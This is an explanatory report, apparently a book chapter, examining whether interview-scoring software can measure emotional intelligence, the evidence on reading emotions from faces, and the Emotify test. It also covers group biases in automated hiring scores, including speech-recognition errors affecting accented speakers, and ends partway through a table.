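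## Can software measure emotional intelligence from a recording?

A score for emotional intelligence (EI) can refer to two different things. Some psychologists treat EI as an ability, like arithmetic, and test it with problems that have better and worse answers. Others treat it as a disposition, like extraversion, and measure it with questionnaires. A candidate in an interview scored by software solves no such problems and fills in no questionnaire, so the software has to infer EI from what she says and perhaps from how she sounds or looks.

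### An ability or a disposition

John Mayer and Peter Salovey set out the best-known ability model in 1997. Its four parts are perceiving emotions, using them to help thinking, understanding how they arise and change, and managing them in oneself and others. Suppose Maya, the traineeship applicant, has to tell a colleague that his project is over. She might notice that his smile looks forced, work out that he is more embarrassed than angry, and save the details until they are alone.

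Mayer and Salovey worked with David Caruso to turn the model into a test, the MSCEIT, published in 2002. For some questions, test-takers look at a face and rate how strongly it expresses each of several emotions. For others, they read about a situation and rate how well various actions would change someone's mood.

Unlike an arithmetic test, a test of emotional intelligence has no obvious answer key, because nobody can prove that a face is moderately sad. One solution is consensus scoring, which credits an answer according to the share of a large reference group that chose it. If 60% of the group called the face moderately sad and 15% called it very sad, the first answer earns 0.60 and the second 0.15. The MSCEIT's developers also made a key from the answers of 21 emotion researchers, and the two keys gave almost the same results. This agreement is reassuring, but under either key, a person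 who notices something most people miss loses points for it.

Later tests define the right answer differently. In the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding (STEU), it comes from a theory about which events cause which emotions. In the Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM), it comes from experts' judgements about the best response to a situation. In the Geneva Emotion Recognition Test (GERT), people watch short clips of actors, and the right answer is the emotion the actor was trying to portray.

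EI questionnaires ask people to rate themselves on statements such as "I can tell how my friends are feeling". Someone who often misreads friends may sincerely agree, because friends don't always point out the mistake. When Marc Brackett and Mayer compared the MSCEIT with two questionnaires in 2003, the correlations were 0.21 and 0.18. Each questionnaire shared less than 5% of its variation with the MSCEIT, so someone could easily score high on one and low on the other.

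The questionnaires once seemed to predict job performance much better than ability tests. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Dana Joseph and Daniel Newman estimated correlations with performance of 0.18 for ability tests and 0.47 for broad EI questionnaires, after statistical corrections. A correlation of 0.47 would make a questionnaire a better predictor than a structured interview. But in 2015, Joseph, Newman and two colleagues lowered that estimate to 0.29. They also showed that the questionnaires mostly measured qualities psychologists already had names for, since the correlation fell to about zero once they accounted for cognitive ability, ability EI, three of the Big Five traits, and people's confidence in themselves and ratings of their own performance.

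Ability tests are more likely to measure something distinct, but on average they added very little to predictions of job performance based on cognitive ability and personality. The 2010 analysis found them more useful in jobs with a lot of emotional labour, such as calming angry customers. In jobs with little emotional labour, people with higher EI tended to perform slightly worse.

### The inference behind a score

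Suppose Maya smiles while describing an argument with a colleague. If software uses the smile to score her EI, and an employer uses the score to choose trainees, three things have to be true:

1. The smile shows what she is feeling.
2. What she is feeling shows how skilled she is with emotions.
3. That skill would make her better at the job.

Ability tests of emotional intelligence correlate at only 0.18 with job performance, which limits how much the software's score could help an employer. A correlation of 0.5 between the software's scores and an ability test would be a good result. If nothing else linked the scores to performance, their expected correlation with performance would then be 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09, about as low as the previous section's estimate for an automated personality score. Whether even 0.5 is realistic depends on how well the software can infer feelings from smiles and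 skill from feelings.

### From a face or voice to a feeling

Companies have sold emotion recognition software on the assumption that each emotion has its own facial expression. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) quotes Microsoft, which described its product as detecting eight states, including contempt and "neutral", and called the emotions universal. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it was withdrawing the feature. The EU now bans emotion recognition in workplaces, with narrow exceptions.

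Barrett and her co-authors reviewed studies of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in adults from many cultures, in children and in people blind from birth. A scowl is good evidence of anger only if angry people usually scowl and people who aren't angry rarely do. They found that people scowl when angry, smile when happy and frown when sad more often than chance. But a person may express anger in several ways, and the same expression can accompany different emotions or none.

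Lisa Feldman Barrett told The Times that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry (*Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions*, 2019). Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* gives about 35% for people in urban cultures. The higher figure includes partial scowls, which may explain the difference. At either rate, software that relied on scowls to detect anger would miss most of it.

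It would also raise many false alarms, because anger is rare in a job interview. Suppose candidates are angry in 20 of every 1,000 moments and scowl in 35% of those, which gives 7 angry scowls. If they also scowl in 5% of the other 980 moments, perhaps because they are concentrating, that adds 49 scowls. Only 7 of the 56 scowls, or one in eight, would come from anger. The 20 moments and the 5% are invented, but the same problem arises with any rare emotion.

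Even when professional actors are trying to communicate a feeling, their expressions don't reliably identify it. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* compared actors' poses with ratings of the scenes they were portraying. The poses matched some emotions moderately well, but not nearly well enough for someone to identify an emotion confidently in everyday life. In more intense scenes, the expressions were even less specific to one emotion.

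Emotion researchers Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner replied in the same journal issue that Barrett and her co-authors had tested too narrow a theory. They argued that people express dozens of emotions through the face, body and voice together. If so, the failure of six textbook expressions to reliably indicate emotions is weak evidence about how informative the whole pattern is. In 2021, Cowen and colleagues used software to find 16 types of facial expression in six million videos from 144 countries, and each type tended to occur in similar situations around the world. Cowen founded Hume AI, a company that sells software for measuring expression.

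This is good evidence that expressions are not random and have something in common across cultures. It is less helpful for scoring interviews. Knowing that certain expressions are common at weddings and others at funerals doesn't help distinguish 800 candidates who are all answering the same questions alone in front of a camera. The videos also came without any record of what the people in them felt.

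Newer systems combine the face and voice with the candidate's words, as the critics recommend. *EMMR*, the 2026 scoring method that turns emotional cues into text, argues that a candidate may claim to be confident while a hesitant voice or tense face suggests anxiety or low assertiveness. That is plausible, but a candidate may also be tense because she badly wants the job. A recruiter can check the recording for a cue that the system cites, such as raised eyebrows, but can't confirm that the candidate felt surprised.

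Adding the emotional cues brought the system's personality scores closer to human ratings, but this does not show that it identified the emotions correctly. A cue can help predict an observer's impression even if it is a poor guide to the candidate's feelings. *Facial Expressions and Emotion Labels Are Separate Initiators of Trait Inferences* reports an experiment on first impressions in which people judged a scowling face to be less agreeable, conscientious, emotionally stable, extraverted and open than a smiling one, whatever emotion they believed it showed. Detecting smiles could therefore improve the predictions of a model trained on such judgements, even if the model could not detect happiness.

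The voice is no easier to interpret, since *EMMR*'s audio model apparently mistook low, slow speech for sadness.

### From a feeling to a skill

Even perfect emotion recognition would not measure emotional intelligence, because feeling or showing an emotion is different from being good with emotions. A person can be visibly delighted and fail to notice that everyone else in the room is upset.

The clearest problem is measuring how well someone perceives emotions. Maya records her asynchronous video interview alone, so her face can't show how well she reads other people's feelings.

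Managing emotions is harder to rule out. If Maya stays calm while describing a colleague who insulted her, she may be controlling her anger well, but she may also have stopped caring months ago or have a face that rarely shows much. These explanations have different implications for EI, but they look the same on the recording.

The *Emotify Information Brief* (2020), from the hiring-test vendor Criteria Corp, defines emotion perception as including both the appraisal and the expression of emotion. A score for how clearly someone conveys feelings might therefore capture a small part of EI. A vendor of such a score would still have to show that expressive people are better at the rest of EI, and more expression isn't necessarily better. For example, a nurse who shows a patient every worry is expressive but isn't managing the patient's feelings well.

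Miners, Côté and Lievens argue in *Assessing the Validity of Emotional Intelligence Measures* that test developers often overlook the mental processes that produce a response. They say developers should define the ability, describe what happens in a person's mind when they use it, and gather evidence that the test calls on those processes. The process is fairly easy to imagine for a test in which people name the emotion on a face. The person looks at the face, compares it with what they know and chooses an answer. It is much harder to explain why skill at reading other people should make someone smile more at a webcam.

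The candidate's words are more promising. Criteria's score reports include suggested interview questions, such as one about a time when someone's emotions didn't seem to match their words. Maya could answer that a colleague kept saying he was fine but had stopped joining the team for lunch, so she asked him about it privately. This shows some understanding of emotion, and software could assess it from the transcript. But the software would have only Maya's account, and she may have misread a colleague who was just trying to save money. A fluent candidate can also describe an ordinary kindness better than a less fluent candidate can describe a remarkable one.

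### Checking a score against an EI test

The direct way to validate EI scores from interviews is to give the same people an established EI ability test and check whether the scores agree. The interview studies in the preceding sections don't provide this evidence, because their models were trained to match ratings of personality, competencies or interview performance. A high score for teamwork or agreeableness can't substitute for a measure of EI, even though it may sound like one.

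*Measuring Performance-based Emotional Intelligence through an AI Chatbot* shows how such a validation could work. In the study, 725 full-time employees exchanged typed messages with a chatbot for about 40 minutes, then answered questions about how to handle emotional situations. The researchers trained a model to predict the answers from the conversations and tried it on 118 other employees, who also took tests of cognitive ability and of personal intelligence (a related skill in understanding personalities) and reported on their behaviour at work.

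The design has an advantage over most interview research because the model learned from people's performance on a test, not from strangers' impressions of them. The study reports "good" split-half reliability, meaning that scores based on two halves of the data agreed, and "reasonable" convergent and discriminant validity. With 118 people, though, the estimates are imprecise. A true correlation of 0.30 could easily come out anywhere from 0.13 to 0.46. Split-half reliability also can't show whether a person would get a similar score on another day.

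The result suggests that people's words carry some information about EI. It is not evidence that their voices or faces do, and 40 minutes of conversation provides far more material than a 90-second answer.

Hirevue's published evidence on EI comes from games. Leutner and colleagues reported correlations of 0.36 to 0.45 between the company's EI games and established tests of related abilities, including the STEM and a short version of the GERT. The games and tests share about 13% to 20% of their variation. Leutner and colleagues rightly pointed out that measures in different formats normally agree less than measures in the same format. But a game can set emotional problems for the candidate to solve, while a recording of someone discussing a project deadline provides less evidence of emotional ability. A vendor who claims higher agreement for a recording should therefore be able to show the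 data.

### Emotify: making the candidate read faces

Criteria's Emotify takes the opposite approach to emotion recognition. The candidate looks at faces and the software marks the answers, so nobody has to infer what the candidate feels. The test takes about 20 minutes and has three parts:

| Part | What the candidate does | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Matching Faces | Decides whether a word matches the emotion on a face | 30 rounds of 3 seconds |
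| Emotional Ties | Reads about everyday situations and identifies the emotions that would result | 20 rounds of up to a minute |
| Emotions in Action | Chooses the best way to manage an emotion in a short story | 14 rounds of up to a minute |

Criteria Corp's *Emotify*, a newer description of the product, lists only 10 rounds of Emotional Ties. The company would need to check whether reliability figures for a longer version still apply to a shorter one.

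Tests of this kind are difficult to fake because a candidate has to identify the emotion correctly to score well. Research on employed adults also gives them some support. *It Works Without Words* describes a face-matching test that its developers validated against other measures of EI, cognitive ability and personality. They left language out because language skill affects scores on most tests of emotion recognition, which is a serious drawback when many people work in a second language. Emotify's Matching Faces task, however, gives a candidate three seconds to read an emotion word, examine a face and decide whether they match, so a slow reader may score low despite recognising the expression.

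The evidence that Emotify measures a stable quality is decent. When 322 people took it twice, about two weeks apart, their scores correlated at 0.77. The overall score also had a respectable correlation of 0.57 with the STEU, an established test.

The evidence for the separate parts is weaker. Criteria also compared Matching Faces with the STEU and found a correlation of 0.40. But the STEU tests whether people understand the causes of emotions, not whether they can recognise emotions in a face. The brief omits the most important comparison, between Matching Faces and an established test of recognising emotions in faces.

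Emotions in Action correlated with the STEM at 0.38, which Criteria corrects to 0.72. The usual correction for unreliability divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If Criteria used this method, the square root was 0.38 ÷ 0.72, or about 0.53, which would also be the reliability of each test if the two were equally reliable. The corrected figure estimates how closely the tests would agree if both were perfectly reliable, but employers have to make decisions using scores from the actual, imperfect test.

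In a brief, Criteria Corp reports small correlations between emotional intelligence (EI) scores and workplace outcomes, although it calls them "strong correlations". Among 931 people, Emotify scores correlated at −0.19 with agreeing that they experienced a lot of conflict at work and at −0.12 with difficulty getting through stressful events. In another group of 770, Emotions in Action scores correlated at 0.22 with resilience. All of these outcomes were self-reported, although the company argues in the same brief that self-reports are less suitable for measuring EI in recruitment.

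The company adds that people with below-average scores were twice as likely to report conflict. A test can show a difference that large even when it predicts very little. If one person in ten reports a lot of conflict, a correlation of −0.19 means that roughly 13% of the lower-scoring half and 7% of the higher-scoring half report it. Most of the people an employer would reject by excluding the lower half would therefore not be people who report a lot of conflict.

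Criteria Corp's case study *Emotify Helps Companies Hire Well-Rounded Team Players* compared Emotify scores with managers' performance ratings for 113 South African employees. The average rating was 5.99 for employees with average or higher scores and 4.67 for those with below-average scores. The case study doesn't report how many people were in each group, how much the ratings varied or what the correlation was, so readers can't tell whether a few poor performers produced most of the difference. It also doesn't separate EI from cognitive ability, which could help someone do well both on a timed test and at work.

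Barrett's work also raises a problem for face-reading tests. If angry people usually don't scowl, a candidate who matches a scowl with the word "angry" has shown that she knows a convention. She may still fail to notice when a colleague is angry.

### The complaint that Emotify resembles an autism test

On 6 October 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its Northern California affiliate asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria over its Emotify test. According to the ACLU (2026), Emotify closely mirrors clinical tests for autism and related conditions, and may screen out qualified people who have them. The group argues that the test is probably a disability-related inquiry or medical examination, which state and federal law forbid before a conditional job offer.

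Emotify's Matching Faces task is similar to the "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" test described by Barrett and colleagues, one of the most widely used tasks in autism research. That test asks people to match photographs of the area around the eyes with words for mental states. Matching Faces instead shows the whole face and imposes a three-second limit. Emotify's other two parts use written situations and are less like the test.

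There is good reason to suspect that autistic candidates get lower scores, though similarity alone doesn't prove it. In 2013, Mirko Uljarevic and Antonia Hamilton combined 48 papers on emotion recognition and found that autistic people scored lower by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.41 after a correction for unpublished results. If the gap in Emotify's overall scores were 0.41 standard deviations, about 34% of autistic candidates would pass a cut-off that half of non-autistic candidates passed. Criteria Corp could settle the question by testing both groups and publishing the results. It currently advertises that employers can compare candidates "with no influence from self-report or other potential biases".

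A lower pass rate might be defensible if the job depended on reading faces quickly. Criteria recommends Emotify especially for managers, sales and customer service, where the case is strongest, but it also calls the test appropriate for any role. Meta-analytic evidence contradicts that broader claim, because ability EI did not improve performance in jobs with little emotional labour. An autistic applicant for a data-entry job could miss out on an interview because of a skill the job hardly uses.

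The complaint also covers Criteria's personality tests and AI video interviews, and extends an argument the ACLU had already made against another vendor, Aon. *In re Aon Consulting FTC Act complaint* (2024) alleged that Aon's personality questionnaire, ADEPT-15, measures characteristics that are close proxies for autism, depression and anxiety. Aon's video interviewing tool builds on the same questionnaire. According to Legal Dive, the Aon complaint describes AI that looks for remarks matching the questionnaire's traits, so a candidate disadvantaged by the questionnaire could face the same disadvantage in the video interview.

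## How group differences enter the scores and grow

A gap between two groups' average scores doesn't prove that a test is biased. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*, give the example of height. A measure that shows men to be taller than women on average is accurate. A test has measurement bias if, for example, it gives different scores to equally conscientious members of two groups. This can happen even when the groups' average scores are the same. If the women in a sample are more conscientious than the men, a test that gives both the same average is biased against the women.

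Conscientiousness can't be measured directly, so researchers compare the software's scores with human ratings of the same people. If the gap between groups is wider in the scores than in the ratings, that suggests the software has added to it. This comparison can't reveal a prejudice that the software learned from the raters.

Researchers describe such gaps in two ways. The standardised difference, d, is the gap between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The adverse impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. If an employer invites 30% of women and 20% of men to the next round, the ratio is 0.67. US practice is to treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

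### The training sample and its raters

A model trained only on white candidates may misjudge other people because it has never learned how they show competence. In one large test, however, using a more balanced sample made little difference. Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues (2023), in *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly*, used data from 2,501 real applicants for American service jobs. The applicants had answered five questions on video, and the researchers trained models to predict whether the company had moved each one to the next stage. Making the white, Black and Hispanic groups equally large added only about 0.01 to the adverse impact ratio. The researchers' other adjustments had already added many minority applicants to the data, which may hide part of the effect.

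The gap in the company's decisions was much bigger. The company had passed 60% of white applicants, 46% of Black applicants and 37% of Hispanic applicants. A model trained to copy these decisions can match them more closely by using any cue that separates the groups, whether the gap came from prejudice or from real differences in how well people answered.

Raters can also respond to things that have nothing to do with the answer. In *To Trust, or Not to Trust?*, Leong, Roohr and colleagues (2019) had two people label interviewees' gender, race, age, weight, attractiveness and accent, and the room behind them. A model using only these labels predicted whether an answer had an above-average rating about as well as a model that analysed the recordings. On a measure that penalises both missed and false positives, the label model scored 0.74 and the recording model 0.73, while calling every answer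 above average scored 0.68.

That result probably exaggerates the bias. Each person gave eight answers, and the same person's answers could appear in both the training and the test data. A combination such as "woman, 36 to 45, overweight, blank wall" can identify one person, so the model may have recognised people whose other answers had scored well.

### Features that stand in for gender

Removing gender from the data doesn't stop a model from inferring it. Rottman, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*, give the example of the phrase "my husband". If the managers in the training data gave men lower ratings, the phrase could raise a candidate's score merely because the speaker is probably a woman.

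*Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning* (Booth, Hickman and colleagues, 2021), a second study by the team that gave the height example, measured how much each channel reveals about a person's gender. From 733 people who recorded mock interviews, the researchers selected 262 men and 262 women with almost identical average hireability ratings. They trained models on these ratings and simulated an employer who picks the top 10%. The table gives averages over 100 runs. The second column shows how often the software correctly identified the woman when given one man and one woman.

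| Input | Tells the woman from the man | Correlation with hireability ratings | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 73% | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| Voice | 99% | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| Face and body movement | 79% | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| All three | 98% | 0.46 | 0.76 |

The raters had given men and women the same scores on average, so the ratings contained no average gap for the models to learn. Any gap in the models' scores had to come from another source, such as chance or the features.

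Chance alone can push the ratio well below 1. If an employer drew 52 names at random from 262 men and 262 women, the ratio would average about 0.82, because the calculation always divides the lower selection rate by the higher one. Nearly half of such draws would fall below 0.8. The 100 runs don't remove this problem, since they all used the same people. The combined model's ratio of 0.76 is therefore weak evidence of unfairness. The 0.52 for face and body movement is much harder to explain by chance, and those scores were also clearly less accurate for men than for women.

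### A gap that grew from 0.09 to 0.49

In the team's other study, 511 students recorded answers to six questions for a hypothetical job. At least three trained raters scored each student on the Big Five, perceived intelligence and hireability. The researchers trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on about 7,900 measurements of the students' words, voices, faces and movements. They left gender out of the inputs.

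The table compares the gender gap in the raters' scores with the gap in the software's scores. The adverse impact ratios again assume that an employer selects the top 10%.

| Quality | Higher average | Gap in ratings (d) | Gap in software's scores (d) | Impact ratio, ratings | Impact ratio, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Women | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Agreeableness | Women | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
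| Conscientiousness | Women | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Emotional stability | Men | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Openness | Women | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Perceived intelligence | Women | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Hireability | Women | 0.11 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Every gap between women and men was larger in the software's scores than in the ratings, and all but one favoured women. For extraversion, the ratios imply that the 51 students with the highest ratings included about 34 women and 17 men. The 51 with the highest software scores would include about 42 women and 9 men.

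The ratios for some other qualities are less dependable. For hireability, the ratio fell from 1.00 to 0.70 because about four of the 51 places went to women instead of men, which could easily happen by chance. The agreeableness scores correlated with the ratings at only 0.03, so they were useless for either gender.

Automated scores favour women in some cases and men in others. Booth and colleagues cite earlier work on in-person mock interviews, where automated scores for professional and social skills were often substantially higher for men. An employer therefore can't correct a tool's scores without first checking which gender that tool favours.

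### Why a gap can grow

Group differences grow partly because predicted scores cluster near the average. When there is little evidence about a person, a score near the average is the most accurate prediction. This clustering shrinks the differences between individuals, so the same gap between men and women becomes larger by comparison.

Suppose the software is calibrated, meaning that people who get a score of 5 have an average rating of 5, and likewise for every other score. If its scores correlate with the ratings at ρ, their spread is smaller by exactly that factor:

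standard deviation of scores = ρ × standard deviation of ratings

Now suppose the software keeps the raters' gap in full, so that women's average score equals their average rating and the same is true for men. The gap in points hasn't changed, but dividing it by the smaller standard deviation gives:

gap in scores = d / ρ

For openness, d was 0.13 and ρ was 0.34, so the formula predicts a gap of 0.38, close to the actual 0.39. For extraversion, it predicts 0.09 / 0.47 = 0.19, far below the actual 0.49. For conscientiousness and emotional stability, it predicts gaps above 1, but the actual gaps were 0.61 and 0.66. The model apparently kept only part of the raters' gap for these two traits. The close match for openness may therefore be partly a coincidence.

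Compression of the scores alone is unlikely to explain the gap in extraversion. Random forests are not necessarily calibrated, and averaging many trees can compress the scores more than the formula assumes. But to explain the whole gap, the scores' standard deviation would have to be only 18% of the ratings' (0.09 / 0.49), and Booth and colleagues report that the software's scores ran from about 3 to 6 and the ratings from 1 to 7.

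The model probably also used cues that differ between men and women. For example, raters might associate a lively, high-pitched voice with extraversion but adjust for women's voices usually being higher. A model that used pitch without this adjustment would rate women as more extraverted than the raters did. The study didn't test this explanation.

The study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 provides a clearer case of squeezing. For comparison, the researchers trained a smaller model on observers' ratings. Observers rated women 0.31 standard deviations higher than men on extraversion, or about 0.26 points on the five-point scale. In the trained model's scores, the gap was only about 0.12 points. But those scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, compared with 0.83 for the ratings, so the smaller gap in points amounted to 0.44 standard deviations. An employer who ranks candidates by the model's scores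 would therefore see a wider gap than one who ranks them by the observers' ratings.

### Where the cut-off falls

The same scores can pass or fail the 0.8 test depending on how many people an employer selects. Suppose the 800 applicants for Maya's traineeship come from two groups of 400, whose average scores differ by 0.3 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, the results are:

| Number selected | From the higher-scoring group | From the lower-scoring group | Adverse impact ratio |
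|---|---|---|---|
| 533 (top two-thirds) | 288 | 245 | 0.85 |
| 400 (top half) | 224 | 176 | 0.79 |
| 80 (top tenth) | 50 | 30 | 0.60 |
| 40 (top twentieth) | 26 | 14 | 0.54 |

Vendors can therefore get reassuring results by testing a lenient cut-off. In *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations*, Singhania, Unnam and Aggarwal (2020) tested software from their employer, Aspiring Minds, which is owned by the assessment vendor SHL. The ratios for race and gender were all acceptable when the software rejected the bottom third of candidates. Software with a gap of 0.3 standard deviations between groups would also pass that test, but it would fail badly if an employer interviewed only the top tenth.

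### Better raters and fewer revealing features

Singhania and colleagues took more care over ratings than most researchers. They collected 5,845 video answers from 810 jobseekers, mostly in India, Britain and the United States, and recruited 31 raters from several ethnic groups. At least five of them rated each video for positive emotion, confidence and engagement. The differences in error between racial groups and between men and women were mostly below 20% of a standard deviation, and the largest was 23%.

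This is good evidence that software can match a diverse panel's ratings about equally well for different groups, but weaker evidence that those ratings were right. The researchers dropped raters whose scores differed too much from everyone else's, which made the ratings more consistent but could also have excluded raters who were right.

Another remedy is to remove the features that reveal a person's group. In the study with equal numbers of men and women, Booth and colleagues repeatedly trained a model to predict gender and deleted the ten most useful features each time, until it did no better than chance. The adverse impact ratio for the combined model rose from 0.76 to 0.87, and the scores became equally accurate for men and women. But the scores' correlation with the hireability ratings fell from 0.46 to 0.38.

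The process removed all 250 visual features and all but 8 of the 125 voice features, but only about a third of the verbal ones. An employer could have reached the same ratio more simply by using the original text model, which also had a ratio of 0.87 and a correlation of 0.45. But the text model could still predict gender fairly well and was slightly less accurate for men.

HireVue made a similar choice when it phased out tone of voice as well as facial analysis, as the company's Lindsey Zuloaga explains in AIM Media House's *Navigating the Diversity–Validity Dilemma*.

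### Changing how the model learns

Developers can also change the training data. Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues added copies of successful Black and Hispanic applicants' records until all three groups had the same pass rate in the data. In the most accurate transcript-based model, this raised the ratio from 0.71 to 0.74 for Black applicants and from 0.63 to 0.65 for Hispanic applicants, with almost no change in accuracy. Both ratios were still below 0.8. Making the training data favour minority applicants raised the ratios more but tended to make the models less accurate.

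A more direct method is to penalise the gap during training. Ordinary training looks for the formula with the smallest prediction error, while penalised training minimises a total such as:

prediction error + b × gap between groups

Suppose formula A has an error of 0.50 and a gap of 0.40, and formula B has an error of 0.52 and a gap of 0.10. When b is 0, the software selects A. When b is 0.1, adding b times the gap to the error gives 0.54 for A and 0.53 for B, so the software selects B, which has slightly less accurate predictions but a much smaller gap.

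Rottman and colleagues, who all worked for HireVue, tried the penalty on real video interviews, and also tried removing features that both widened the gap and made predictions worse. Both methods reduced group differences while maintaining predictive validity, and the penalty worked better. Speer, Hickman and colleagues (2025) later tested the penalty in simulations and six real assessment settings in *Addressing the Diversity-Validity Dilemma in Personnel Selection*. It predicted outcomes about as well as other methods, with a lower risk of adverse impact.

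Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, found that adjusting a nonlinear model to shrink group gaps necessarily creates predictive bias, meaning that the same score predicts different performance for different groups. If the most accurate predictions are 3.4 for one candidate and 3.0 for another from a different group, but the adjusted model gives both 3.2, the employer will underestimate the first candidate and overestimate the second. The adjustment may even penalise high-scoring members of the racial minorities it is supposed to help.

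This finding doesn't contradict Speer and colleagues' results, because their method extends a linear model. The objection is also strongest when the measure of performance is fair. If supervisors underrate one group, a model that predicts their ratings perfectly will be unfair to that group, and shrinking the gap could bring the scores closer to actual performance.

US law rules out some simpler adjustments. Booth and colleagues found that standardising the features separately for men and women raised the combined model's ratio from 0.76 to 0.81 without reducing accuracy, but the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores by group. Singhania and colleagues suggest that employers could lower the cut-off for a group whose scores are less accurate, which raises the same problem. Their alternative, lowering the cut-off for everyone, avoids the legal problem but leaves more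 people to interview.

A penalty, by contrast, uses group membership only during training, and the trained model then applies one formula to every candidate. Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues expect adjustments before training to be legal, but Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues argue in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) that techniques for removing bias from algorithms create challenges for antidiscrimination law.

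### Are human raters fairer?

Human interviewers are biased too, as defenders of automated scoring point out, so it is useful to compare the two on the same candidates and see whether the software is less biased.

The study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 allows this comparison for 685 mock applicants. The table gives gender gaps in standard deviations, and women had the higher average in every case. The attractiveness figures are correlations with ratings that observers made from a few seconds of video.

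| Source of the personality score | Gender gap, extraversion | Gender gap, conscientiousness | Attractiveness, extraversion | Attractiveness, conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Human observers | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Trained model | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

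Observers rated attractive people as more extraverted. This link was significantly weaker in the scores from all three models, which is the software's clearest advantage. The models used only transcripts, so faces couldn't directly affect their scores. Some link remained, perhaps because attractive people describe themselves as slightly more extraverted.

The software was no fairer than human observers on gender overall. Observers saw a much larger difference in extraversion between men and women than the self-reports showed, and the models produced gaps at least as large as the observers'. For conscientiousness, the gap in observers' ratings was similar to the one in self-reports, so observers may have detected a real difference. GPT-3.5's scores showed a significantly smaller conscientiousness gap than observers' ratings. Scores correlated only weakly with age (at most 0.07) and education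 (at most 0.21), and the models did not differ significantly from observers on either.

Zhang, Koutsoumpis and colleagues suggest that the GPT models had smaller gender gaps than the trained model because they learned from much more varied data. A simpler explanation may be that the trained model squeezed its scores into a narrower range, which makes a gap larger relative to the spread of scores. GPT-4's extraversion scores were about twice as spread out as the trained model's, and its gender gap in points was larger, at about 0.17 compared with 0.12. These figures come from old models, so they are weak evidence about the gaps in current ones.

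Software looks less favourable in data on real hiring decisions. The table compares the company's decisions in the study by Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues with models' predictions of those decisions from transcripts. The figures for the models assume that each model passes half of the applicants, about the same share as the company did.

| Who decides | Ratio, Black to white applicants | Ratio, Hispanic to white applicants | Agreement with the company |
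|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 0.77 | 0.62 | – |
| Average of all transcript models | 0.87 | 0.80 | 62.5% |
| Most accurate transcript model | 0.71 | 0.63 | 69.6% |

The average model looks much fairer than the company, but it predicted the company's decisions poorly, compared with the 50.6% agreement that rejecting everyone would have achieved. Random choices produce no systematic gap between groups, so a model can reduce adverse impact by being inaccurate. The most accurate model, which a vendor would be most likely to sell, was slightly worse than the company for Black applicants and about the same for Hispanic applicants.

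Neither set of ratios shows how much of the gap was bias. The data didn't include job performance, so nobody can check whether the company or the software rejected more applicants who would have done the job well.

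## Language, accent, disability and culture

A candidate's accent can affect the score even when a model scores only the transcript. The speech recogniser that produces the transcript makes more mistakes with some speakers than with others, and the model scores those mistakes as if the candidate had said them.

### How a misheard word lowers a score

Suppose Wei, who learned English as an adult, applies for the same traineeship as Maya. One question is how typical it is for her work to be disorganised. She answers, "That is not typical of me. I plan my week on Sunday, I keep a list, and I finish every task before I leave."

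The software transcribes this as "That is now typical of me. I plane my week on Sunday, I keep a least, and I finish every tax before I live."

Engineers measure such mistakes with the word error rate. They count the words the software replaced, left out or inserted, and divide the total by the number of words spoken. Wei spoke 24 words and the software replaced 5, so the rate is 5 / 24, or 21%.

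Suppose a simple scoring program starts at 3 and adds 0.4 for each of the words "plan", "list", "finish" and "task". Wei's real answer would score 4.6 for conscientiousness, but the transcript would score 3.4 because "finish" is the only one of those words transcribed correctly. A language model might do better, since the rest of the transcript still describes an organised person. But "now typical" in the transcript reverses her meaning, and a model that took it literally would conclude that she is usually disorganised.

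According to *Lost in Transcription* (2026), errors in automatic subtitles also lower human readers' evaluations of both the speaker and the content.

### Error rates by group

In 2005, the best speech recognisers got 20% to 30% of words wrong. According to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026), the best now average about 4.4%, with error rates of about 2% for people reading aloud and 5% to 12% for spontaneous speech, which is closer to an interview answer.

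These averages hide large differences between speakers. The best-known evidence is a 2020 study by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, who tested five commercial systems on Black and white Americans. *TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on emergency calls in the Caribbean, summarises that study and later work on Jamaican Patois. In *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination* (2025), the legal scholar Natalie Sheard examined figures that HireVue published in 2022 for its transcription supplier. *Comparison of performance of automatic recognizers for stutters in speech* tested OpenAI's Whisper on stuttered speech. The figures for deaf speakers come from a 2024 study cited in the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025).

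| Speakers | Recogniser | Word error rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Americans | Five commercial systems, 2020 | 35% | 19% for white Americans |
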